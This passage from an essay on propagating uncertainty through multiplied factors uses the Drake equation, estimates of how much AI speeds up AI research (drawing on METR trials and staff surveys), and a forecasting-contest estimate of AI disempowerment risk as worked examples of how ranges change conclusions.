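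A known exponent below 1 reduces uncertainty. If labor uplift has an error factor of 2, raising it to the power 0.55 gives a software research speedup with an error factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. But the exponent is itself a guess, and the importance of that guess depends on the size of the uplift. In logarithms, the step is a multiplication:

$$\ln(\text{software research speedup}) = \text{labor exponent} \times \ln(\text{labor uplift})$$

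With no uplift, the logarithm on the right is zero and the exponent makes no difference. The logarithm grows with the uplift, so the same error in the exponent changes the speedup by a larger factor. At Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x for labor uplift, an exponent of 0.7 gives a software speedup only 1.2 times as large as an exponent of 0.3 does. At an uplift of 4x the ratio is 1.7, and at 30x it is 3.9.

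Kwa's coding share is also an exponent. In late 2025, when Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level, a coding share of 60% would have implied a labor uplift 1.2 times as high as a share of 40%. At eight times the old level, the uplift would be 1.5 times as high. So the same uncertainty about how researchers used to spend their time now creates more uncertainty about the uplift.

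Usually both the exponent and the uplift are uncertain. Goodman's formula covers this case too, because the right-hand side above is a product of two uncertain quantities. For two independent quantities $a$ and $L$, it becomes

$$V(aL) = E(a)^2 V(L) + E(L)^2 V(a) + V(a)V(L).$$

Suppose the labor exponent has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.12, and the labor uplift has an error factor of 2. If the median uplift is 4x, the software speedup has an error factor of about 1.6, and uncertainty about the exponent accounts for a third of the variance in the logarithm of the speedup. If the median uplift is 30x, the error factor is about 2.2 and the exponent accounts for three quarters of the variance. The exponent becomes the larger source of uncertainty at an uplift of about 7x. Above that point, better evidence on how research depends on labor and compute would improve the estimate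 more than better measurements of staff productivity.

### The chance of passing a threshold

If a lognormal estimate has median $m$ and its logarithm has standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of exceeding a threshold $T$, such as Anthropic's doubling of progress, is

$$P(X > T) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(m/T)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the median is below the threshold, the logarithm is negative, and a larger $\sigma$ brings the fraction up toward zero. Since $\Phi(0)$ is 50%, more spread raises the chance of passing a threshold above the best guess. It lowers the chance of passing one below. In both cases the chance moves toward 50% and never crosses it.

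| Error factor of each of the five factors | Chance that the product exceeds 5x | Chance that it exceeds 10x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 88% | 22% |
| 2 | 67% | 39% |
| 3 | 61% | 43% |

The best guess is 7.6x in every row, so a person who compares only that figure with the thresholds will always conclude that the product is above 5x and below 10x.

The rule applies to medians, and comparing a mean with a threshold can mislead. With error factors of 2, the product's mean is 11.8x, but the product is still more likely than not to be below 10x.

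Suppose a company's median estimate of its labor uplift is 4x, below the 5.3x that doubles overall progress in Greenblatt's chain. The chance that progress has doubled is 13% if the uplift has an error factor of 1.5, and 25% if the error factor is 2. Both figures are based on a known exponent and software share, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### When a point estimate is good enough

Point estimates work well if the calculation only multiplies independent factors and the goal is to estimate the center of the result. Multiplying the factors' means gives the mean of the result, and multiplying their medians gives approximately the median if the factors are roughly lognormal. Multiplying a mix of means and medians gives a number that is hard to interpret.

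Multiplying best guesses also works if the ranges are narrow or the later steps compress them. The later steps in Greenblatt's chain turn a labor uplift of 4x, with a 90% range of 2x to 8x, into an overall progress speedup with a median of 1.76x and a range of 1.3x to 2.4x. The mean is 1.80x, so the choice between mean and median hardly matters.

A point estimate is enough to judge whether a quantity exceeds a threshold if the estimate is far from the threshold relative to its uncertainty. Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic's labor uplift in April 2026 was 1.55x. With an error factor of 2, the chance that the uplift exceeded the 5.3x threshold would be about one in 560, and with an error factor of 3 it would still be only 3%. A careful analysis of the ranges would therefore have been unlikely to change the conclusion that month, though it could change the conclusion for a company near 4x.

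The case for using point estimates more widely is that they are easier to check than ranges. *Making better estimates with scarce information* gives the example of a driver claiming fuel costs, who can cite the manufacturer's efficiency figure and let anyone verify it. A range would depend on the driver's judgment about how the car has aged. The post also warns that readers may trust a calculated range too much when its inputs were rough guesses. But a point estimate is also a distribution, as the post concedes, and few people would defend giving a single value of the labor exponent a 100% chance.

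## How ranges changed the answer to the Drake equation

Astronomers spent decades using point estimates for quantities far less certain than the labor exponent. In 1961 Frank Drake proposed a formula for $N$, the number of civilizations in the Milky Way whose signals we could detect:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

- $R_*$ is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
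- $f_p$ is the share of those stars that have planets.
- $n_e$ is how many habitable planets a star with planets has on average.
- $f_l$ is the fraction of habitable planets on which life arises.
- $f_i$ is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves.
- $f_c$ is the fraction of intelligent civilizations that become detectable.
- $L$ is the number of years for which a civilization stays detectable.

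The product of the first six factors is the number of detectable civilizations that appear each year. Multiplying by $L$ gives the number that exist at any one time, just as a college that admits 500 students a year to a four-year program has 2,000 students. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) notes that the equation still has no clear estimates.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Introduction to the Statistical Drake Equation* (2010) reprints a worked example from Carl Sagan's book *Cosmos*. Sagan started with 400 billion stars and guessed that a third have planets, that each of those stars has two planets suitable for life, and that life arises on a third of the suitable planets. If 1% of planets with life produce a technical civilization, about a billion planets have had one at some point. Sagan then multiplied by the share of a planet's lifetime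 during which its civilization exists. That share is about one in 100 million if civilizations usually destroy themselves within decades, which leaves ten civilizations in the galaxy now. If one civilization in a hundred survives for geological ages, the share is about 1% and the galaxy has ten million.

Most published answers are optimistic too. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) collected dozens of estimates of $N$, ranging from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them were above 100. The paradox is that if the galaxy has so many civilizations, we should have seen some sign of them. It goes back to 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues where all the aliens were.

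$N$ is the average number of civilizations, and the actual count varies around it. *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (2021) shows that if civilizations appear and die out at random, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent events. The chance of an empty galaxy is then $e^{-N}$, which is 37% if $N$ is 1 but about 4 in $10^{44}$ if $N$ is 100. Someone who is sure that $N$ is 100 should therefore be astonished to find nobody.

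### Nine factors between 0 and 0.2

Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show how much certainty about the factors affects the answer. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilization arises around a given star, and the galaxy has 100 billion stars. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, so the best guess for each is 0.1. Multiplying the best guesses gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance, which implies 100 civilizations in the galaxy.

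They then used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing all nine factors at random many times and calculating the chance of an empty galaxy for each draw. The average chance was 21.45%, more than 42 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher than the chance calculated from the point estimates.

The point estimates give the correct mean, but a minority of galaxies with very high $N$, up to 51,200, raise that mean. $N$ exceeds 100 only 18% of the time, its median is about 8.8, and it has a 25% chance of being below 1. Multiplying the factors' medians gives the same result as the point estimates, because each median is also 0.1. That product is well above the median of $N$ because the factors are far from lognormal, since a range that reaches down to zero has a long lower tail on a log scale.

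The large error comes from the last step. The chance of an empty galaxy is the average of $e^{-N}$ over all possible values of $N$, but the point-estimate method calculates $e^{-N}$ only at the average $N$. This is Jensen's inequality again, with a function that bends far more sharply than any in a speedup estimate. Scott Alexander's *SSC Journal Club* gives a simpler example, in which God flips a coin and makes ten billion alien civilizations if it comes up heads and none if it comes up tails. The mean is five billion, but the chance that there are none is one half.

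### Maccone's lognormal version

Other researchers had already put ranges into the equation. In 2008, Maccone replaced its seven numbers with random variables in *The Statistical Drake Equation*. For example, *SETI and Darwinian Evolution Merged Mathematically* replaces a fixed number of stars with 350 billion, plus or minus 50 billion. By the central limit theorem, $N$ then tends toward a lognormal distribution, as any product of many independent factors does.

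The method is convenient because it needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each factor. It also becomes more accurate with more factors, so *Astrobiology* splits Drake's seven into 49. But the theorem is unreliable when one factor is much more uncertain than the others, and splitting that factor doesn't help if the pieces depend on the same unknown.

Forgan (2008), in *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence*, also objected to relying on averages and used Monte Carlo simulation instead. Forgan's distributions describe how stars, planets and the course of evolution vary across the galaxy, while those of Sandberg and colleagues describe how little we know about the galaxy-wide averages. Uncertainty about the averages, rather than variation across the galaxy, makes an empty galaxy plausible, because a different average raises or lowers the odds on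 every planet at once.

### Ranges from the literature and from biology

Sandberg and colleagues first took their ranges from published estimates. They picked one past estimate at random for each of the seven factors, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. A single run could combine an optimist's view of planets with a pessimist's view of evolution. The median $N$ was 100, but $N$ was below 1 in 30% of runs, which they take to mean that we are alone in the galaxy.

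That 30% depends partly on a few very low estimates, and someone who later looked up the lowest ones found that four of the six they could check did not match their sources. To test whether outliers were responsible, Sandberg and colleagues also resampled the collection, which gave an interval of 27% to 52%. They argue that even the literature's mostly optimistic authors, taken together, leave a good chance that the galaxy is empty, but they don't claim that the literature is right.

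For their second calculation, they chose the ranges themselves:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction where life arises | Calculated from a rate with a median of one origin of life per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude |
| Fraction with intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
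| Fraction detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

All of these distributions except the one for the origin of life are log-uniform, so each order of magnitude within the range is equally likely. For example, a civilization is assumed to be as likely to last 100 to 1,000 years as one billion to ten billion years.

The origin of life has such a wide distribution because nobody knows how it happened. Sandberg and colleagues treat it as a chemical event that occurs at a rate $\lambda$ per unit of volume and time. With a volume $V$ of suitable material and an available time $t$, the chance that it happens at least once on a planet is

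$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}.$$

The available time is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude, depending on whether life could start at any point in a planet's history or only during a rare geological phase. The volume is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude, since the right conditions might exist throughout an ocean or only in thin films near volcanic heat. The rate is the most uncertain of the three. Suppose life began when a chain of molecular units formed by chance in the right order, with four possible units at each position. A chain of 50 units would have about one chance in $10^{30}$ of forming correctly per try, and a chain of 150 about one in $10^{90}$. Being wrong about the length by a factor of three would change the rate by 60 orders of magnitude.

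The two calculations give similar means but very different medians:

| Source of the ranges | Mean $N$ | Median $N$ | Chance that $N$ is below 1 | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | 53 million | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| Sandberg and colleagues' own | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |

Lumina, a company that makes modeling software, rebuilt the model and calculated that multiplying the medians of its seven input distributions would give about 2,000 civilizations and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. The simulated distribution of $N$, the number of civilizations, isn't lognormal. In about half of the simulated draws, life arises on nearly every habitable planet, and $N$ is usually in the hundreds or more. In the rest, life is often so rare that the values of the other factors hardly matter.

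### Updating on an empty sky

These results don't yet take into account that we have seen no aliens. Bayes' rule includes this evidence by giving less weight to each value of $N$ the more strongly it predicts that we would have seen someone. How much the answer changes depends on what we think we would have noticed:

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
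| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization around 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| None within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| None using most of a galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| None has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Searches for signals barely change the odds, because they have covered so little of the galaxy. The absence of settlers changes the odds much more if one assumes that civilizations spread and their settlements last. The settlement result is also the hardest to reproduce. Lumina tried many parameter values for the settlement model and could not match even the general shape of the published distribution.

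The empty sky mostly changes the estimate of the factor that was already most uncertain. It lowers the median fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and $10^{37}$, but the median lifetime of civilizations by a factor of at most about two. Under these distributions, it is much stronger evidence that life rarely starts than that civilizations soon destroy themselves, which is how some people had interpreted it.

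### Does the answer depend on one distribution?

Lumina considers the origin-of-life range implausibly wide and tried narrower ones. Its version of the original model also gave 48% instead of 52%, probably because of a difference in units. The paper describes a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, while Lumina entered 50 units of natural logarithm, which is about 22 orders of magnitude. The table gives Lumina's results along with a calculation for the case in which life arises on every habitable planet:

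| Fraction of habitable planets where life arises | Chance that $N$ is below 1 |
|---|---|
| As Sandberg and colleagues describe it | 52% |
| The same, with a spread of 22 orders of magnitude | 48% |
| Uncertain, averaging 9% | 23% |
| Exactly 16% | 17% |
| 100% | About 10% |

Other ranges lower the figure further. One critic put the fraction between 1% and 100%, made several of the other ranges more optimistic, and got a 6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. But even 6% is enough to make an empty galaxy unsurprising. The original paradox required odds of less than one in a billion billion billion billion, and no reasonable set of ranges gives odds close to that low.

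The conclusion about the observable universe is much less secure. We are alone in it only if $N$ is below about one in ten billion. The other six factors can't bring $N$ below one in 100,000 on their own, even at the bottom of their ranges, so the 38% chance that we are alone depends entirely on the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues point out that even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the origin of life alone leaves a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

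Another objection to the method is that widening a range to reflect ignorance mostly adds very low values, because a fraction can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small. If chemists thought of another way life might have begun, life should seem more likely, but an analyst who only widened the range would make it seem rarer. This is a fair warning about setting ranges mechanically, but the paper's distribution is less one-sided than this objection implies, since it gives an even chance that life arises at least once per habitable planet on average.

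Critics also argue that life must start easily because it appeared soon after Earth formed. Sandberg and colleagues reply that observers can exist only on planets where life started early enough for intelligence to follow, so our own case is weak evidence. Some calculations that use the early start to rule out a low fraction of planets with life begin by assuming that every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Before any evidence is considered, that assumption gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance that life arises on fewer than one planet in 1,000. The two sides disagree about what to assume before looking at the evidence, and a single planet provides too little evidence to settle that.

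### When a probability is itself uncertain

In 2022 an entrant in a forecasting contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, applied the same resampling to the risk that an out-of-control AI would permanently disempower humanity. The model had six steps, all of which had to happen, and 42 people gave a probability for each. Multiplying a typical answer for each step gave 18.7%. The entrant then drew one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied the six and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and the essay offered their geometric mean, 1.6%, as the best estimate of the risk. (It took the mean of the odds and converted it back to a probability.)

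Commenters objected that when the probability of a single event is uncertain, the right figure to use is the average probability. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and nobody can find out which. The chance of disaster is then 25%, and a fair bet has to use that figure. Taking the geometric mean of the odds would instead give a probability of about 9%. In the survey, the ordinary average of the 5,000 results was 9.65%, six times the essay's headline figure.

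The Drake equation is different because one unknown probability applies to billions of planets. If an event has an unknown probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{it happens in one trial}) = E[p], \qquad P(\text{it never happens in } n \text{ trials}) = E[(1-p)^n].$$

If $p$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the chance of the event in one trial is 10%, the same as if $p$ were known to be 0.1. But the chance that it never happens in 100 trials is 50%, compared with about one in 38,000 if $p$ were known to be 0.1. The spread of $p$ matters over 100 trials because the chance of no event is then a nonlinear function of $p$. The risk in the survey is like the first case, because humanity gets only one trial.

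The entrant replied that the spread matters if people can learn more before they act. If a house has either a 1% or a 50% chance of catching fire each year, depending on who wired it, the owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell. This is a good reason to publish the distribution, but it doesn't justify lowering the estimate from 9.65% to 1.6%.

Drawing each step from a different person also splits up the answers of people who are consistently low or high. If one person answers 10% at each of six steps and another answers 99%, their final probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. Mixing their answers step by step gives an average of 2.6%. In the survey, multiplying each person's own six answers and averaging the results gave about 17%, well above 9.65%. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) makes a related point about models in which several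 layers of protection guard humanity against disaster. The combined risk can be higher than it first appears, depending on how the layers are related.

### From counting aliens to measuring speedups

As with the Drake equation, a single best guess for a research speedup doesn't show how likely the true value is to be on the other side of a threshold. In the earlier example of a company with a median labor uplift of 4x, the best guess put overall progress below the 2x threshold, but there was a 25% chance that progress had doubled. Using ranges made about as large a difference in the nine-factor example, where the chance of an empty galaxy rose from practically nothing to 21%. Someone deciding on security precautions could reasonably act on either figure.

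The mean and median are much further apart in the Drake equation than in the AI speedup estimate. In Sandberg and colleagues' calculation, the mean is more than 80 million times the median, because the lifetime of civilizations ranges over a factor of 100 million and the origin-of-life factor ranges over vastly more. In the 4x example, the 90% range of the labor uplift covers only a factor of four, and the mean overall speedup is just 2% above the median.

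A very low factor also affects the two estimates differently. If life almost never starts, $N$ is close to zero however favorable the other factors are. In Greenblatt's chain, even a labor exponent of zero would leave research at its ordinary speed, because $4^0 = 1$ and training compute keeps growing. The overall speedup can't fall below 1x unless AI slows staff down. A log-uniform range for the speedup itself that extended down to 0.001x, copying the Drake method, would include cases where the company's research had nearly stopped.

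The Drake result depends mainly on one factor, so a discovery about the origin of life could change it completely. A speedup estimate usually has no single dominant factor. In the 4x example, the labor uplift and the labor exponent both contribute much of the uncertainty, so even a perfect measurement of staff productivity could leave it unclear whether progress had doubled.

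## Putting a range on each factor

Greenblatt's chain has three uncertain inputs, each with a different kind of evidence. Evidence on labor uplift comes from experiments and surveys. The best statistical evidence on how labor and compute combine comes from 27 data points at four companies. The software share comes from estimates of how fast algorithms improve.

### Trials of labor uplift

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reported METR's randomized trial of 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut their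 time by 20%, but it had added 19%. That means AI slowed them to 0.84x their normal speed, when they thought it had sped them up to 1.25x. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on projects they already knew well that averaged over a million lines of code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The gap between the developers' own estimates and the trial's measurements is still useful, because most later evidence is self-reported.

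METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who returned from the first trial, AI cut task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among the 47 newcomers, it cut task time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. These are speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x. METR thinks these estimates are probably too low and calls the data an unreliable signal.

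The problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

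*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger gains within the same data. The speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. So the missing tasks probably had larger gains too, but the trial can't show how large.

### What staff say

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3x faster with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording. Value matches labor uplift more closely than speed does, because the extra dashboards add little value. Even the value answers may be too high. Seven people answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work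 of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Anthropic's March 2026 poll, which had a median of 4x, asked staff about projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude most of the dashboards, but staff may still misjudge their own speed. By November, Cotra could cite informal reports from Anthropic staff of about 12x, and notes that this fits a separate estimate of roughly 10x. But Cotra worked backward from the company's overall pace to get the 10x, so using it to estimate that pace would be circular. Outsiders can't do much better for now, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment.

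In May 2026 METR published a critique of an earlier Anthropic survey, which had asked 16 staff about the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected to several features of it:

- Sixteen answers were too few.
- The most important question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "<50% chance". Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 49%.
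- The introduction told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule a dangerous level of capability in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk.
- METR's own trial had given it reason to doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their work.

The March poll of 130 people covered the first of these. The loaded wording and the follow-ups would have made the model look less capable, whereas people's estimates of their own productivity tend to make it look more capable. A single correction for "survey bias" would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two questions.

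### Separating bias from random error

A survey answer can be wrong because one person guessed badly, or because everyone tends to err in the same direction. In logarithms, the two errors add to the truth:

$$\ln(\text{answer}) = \ln(\text{true uplift}) + \text{bias} + \text{random error}$$

Averaging $n$ answers shrinks the random error but leaves the bias alone. If $\sigma_b$ is our uncertainty about the bias and $\sigma_e$ is the spread of individual errors, the variance of the average is

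$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}.$$

Suppose each person's answer is very noisy, with an error factor of 4. The average of 130 answers would have an error factor of only 1.13, so a result of 4x would have a 90% range of 3.5x to 4.5x. That range covers only what staff believe, not the actual speedup.

Developers in the 2025 trial overstated their speed by a factor of 1.25/0.84, or about 1.5, which gives some idea of the bias. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged how AI changed those times. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey and experimental results for the same people. Kwa attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply at Anthropic.

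It therefore seems reasonable to assume that Anthropic's staff overstated their uplift by 1.5x, with a range from 1x (no overstatement) to 2.25x. Dividing the survey's 4x by this gives a labor uplift of 2.7x, with a 90% range of 1.7x to 4.1x. Polling 10,000 people would hardly narrow this range, because most of it comes from uncertainty about the overstatement.

Bias does less damage to a trend, but only if it is proportional to the quantity being tracked. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, track the gain from AI, meaning the uplift minus 1. In Anthropic's surveys the uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain doubled about every two months. (They lengthen this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend.) They argue that overstatement would matter little unless it was growing. This is true if staff always overstate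 the gain by the same factor. But if staff always overstate the uplift by a factor of 1.2, the true uplift rose from 1.04x to 3.3x and the gain doubled every 1.2 months, so correcting for the bias would make growth look faster.

It is better to estimate the level of uplift with several methods than with one. For his median of 2x for coding, Kokotajlo treats the 1.04x from METR's second trial as something like a floor, and also draws on the 4x survey and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for all research labor. For labor uplift in spring 2026, we can combine Greenblatt's published guess of 1.55x, Kwa's 2.5x from code output and the corrected survey's 2.7x. Their geometric mean is 2.2x. If the three estimates are draws from a lognormal distribution, the error factor on that mean is about 1.6, which gives a range of 1.3x to 3.5x.

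### The labor exponent

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research gives 0.55 as a guess, and Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, which makes the exponent roughly 0.5. Other estimates also rely on judgment. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* draws partly on surveys that asked AI researchers how tight compute bottlenecks are.

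Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labor and compute replace each other, using wages, staff numbers, compute use and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity of substitution is about 2.6 if companies use about 26% more compute per employee when compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to staff. Their first model gave 2.58, which means labor can easily stand in for compute.

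Their second model measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for a strict bottleneck. The two models disagree because the price of a unit of compute fell, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose even faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute over the same period, which means they were substituting it for labor if compute was getting cheaper, but paying more for something they couldn't replace if experiments were getting more expensive.

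We can't tell from the data which model is right. If the first were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed its estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The second relies on a weaker measurement. Whitfill and Wu had one news report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first model's estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, where labor and compute start to act as bottlenecks for each other.

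How much this matters depends on the uplift. The table uses the CES formula with a weight of 0.55 on labor, a fixed supply of chips and a software share of two thirds:

| Elasticity of substitution | Software speedup at 4x labor uplift | Software speedup at 10x labor uplift | Overall progress at 10x labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.46x | 5.07x | 3.72x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.14x | 3.55x | 2.70x |
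| 0.89 | 2.08x | 3.28x | 2.52x |
| 0.5 | 1.70x | 1.98x | 1.65x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |

The last row is hard to believe because it would mean that, with a fixed stock of chips, better or faster researchers have never sped up progress. But an elasticity of 0.5 is not absurd, and at that value no labor uplift could double overall progress, however large it was. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of human labor could also limit research if AI can do only some parts of it, and so could a shortage of compute for training.

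### The software share

The software share has to be the share in a year without AI help. In Greenblatt's example, it is two thirds in such a year but 81% in a year with a labor uplift of 4x. Using the 81% figure in the formula would count AI's contribution twice.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms are worth about 3.5x as much compute each year. It reaches this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which shows how much training compute alone improves results. To get a share, we also need the growth of training compute. If that triples every year, the rate Kwa uses for compute in general, then

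$$\text{software share} = \frac{\ln 3.5}{\ln 3.5 + \ln 3} = 0.53.$$

The share would be 0.64 if training compute only doubled each year and 0.44 if it grew fivefold. Cotra thinks software research has to go 2.5x to 3x faster for overall progress to double, which implies a share between 0.50 and 0.67. A range of 0.44 to 0.67 covers all these estimates. At a software speedup of 2.14x, the ends of that range give overall speedups of 1.50x and 1.76x, so the share adds the least uncertainty of the three inputs.

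### Choosing a shape

A simulation needs a full distribution, and a low and a high value don't determine one. If someone thinks labor uplift is between 1x and 4x, a uniform distribution makes 3x to 4x as likely as 1x to 2x, while a log-uniform one makes 2x to 4x as likely as 1x to 2x. A lognormal distribution gives more weight to the middle and treats 1x and 4x as the ends of a 90% range, leaving a 10% chance that the true value is outside it. The fourth option is a short list of weighted scenarios, here 40% on 1.55x, 40% on 2.5x and 20% on 4x.

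| Shape | Median | Mean | Chance above 3x | Chance above 5.3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.5x | 2.5x | 33% | 0 |
| Log-uniform | 2x | 2.2x | 21% | 0 |
| Lognormal | 2x | 2.2x | 17% | 1% |
| Scenarios | 2.5x | 2.4x | 20% | 0 |

The zeros come entirely from the hard upper bound. Doubling overall progress requires 5.3x, so an analyst who stops the range at 4x has ruled out doubling before running the simulation. New evidence can't change this, since Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. A hard lower bound of 1x is also a mistake, because METR's first trial measured 0.84x.

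Hard bounds make sense when a factor's definition imposes them. The software share and the labor exponent must both be between 0 and 1, so a normal distribution cut off at those values works for them.

The choice between uniform and log-uniform matters only for wide ranges. For a software share between 0.44 and 0.67, the median is 0.56 with a uniform distribution and 0.54 with a log-uniform one. For a labor uplift between 1x and 30x, the medians are 15.5x and 5.5x.

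Weighted scenarios are suitable when experts disagree about which formula is right. Whitfill and Wu's two elasticities average 1.24, a value that neither of their models supports. It would be better to give some weight to each of easy substitution, Cobb-Douglas and a tight bottleneck, and to use only one of them in each simulated draw.

### Widening the ranges

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Psychologists test this by asking for 90% ranges on questions with known answers, such as the length of a river. Usually, far fewer than 90% of the ranges contain the answer.

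Estimates of AI's effects show similar problems. The measured times in METR's first trial were about twice what the outside experts' forecasts implied. An expert who centered a range on that forecast would have needed an error factor of about 2 just to include the measured result. Ranges calculated with formal statistics can also be too narrow. Whitfill and Wu's larger standard errors imply 90% ranges of 1.5 to 3.7 for their first elasticity and −0.8 to 0.6 for their second. The two ranges come from the same 27 observations but don't overlap, because each allows for noise in the data but not for the possibility that the other model is right.

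Forecasters who know their own record can correct for it. If a fraction $h$ of someone's 90% ranges have contained the truth, then

$$EF_{\text{new}} = EF^{\,1.645/z}, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+h}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the standard bell curve back into a distance from its center.

| Share of past 90% ranges that held the truth | An error factor of 1.5 becomes | An error factor of 2 becomes |
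|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 5.4 |

Someone without a track record can build one in a few weeks by writing down ranges for quantities that will soon be known, such as how long their own tasks take or how the next model scores. If the true values that miss the ranges all fall on the same side, the estimates are biased, and the forecaster should shift the whole range before widening it.

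The next table widens each input's range on the assumption that 70% of such ranges contain the true value. For the exponent and the share, the correction multiplies the distance from the center rather than the error factor.

| Input, spring 2026 | Center | Range from the evidence | Widened 90% range | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor uplift | 2.2x | 1.3x to 3.5x | 1.0x to 4.7x | Lognormal |
| Labor exponent | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Normal, cut off at 0 and 1 |
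| Software share | 0.55 | 0.44 to 0.67 | 0.37 to 0.74 | Normal, cut off at 0 and 1 |

By October 2026 the labor uplift was probably much higher. Dividing the informal 12x by the same 1.5x gives a center of 8x, and keeping the same error factor gives a range of about 3.7x to 17x. Even that range may be too narrow, because we don't know how many people the 12x came from or what they were asked.

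## Handling factors that share an error

The rule for combining error factors assumes that the errors are independent, so they partly cancel. But two factors from the same survey can both be too high for the same reason. Engineers who calculate the risk of nuclear accidents have worked on this problem since the 1970s. In their field, wrongly assuming independence can make a system look a thousand times safer than it is.

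### WASH-1400 and the Lewis review

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, estimated how often a reactor core would melt. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had differed wildly, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Stephen Hanauer, a government safety adviser, had wondered whether anyone should attempt such a study "till we really know how".

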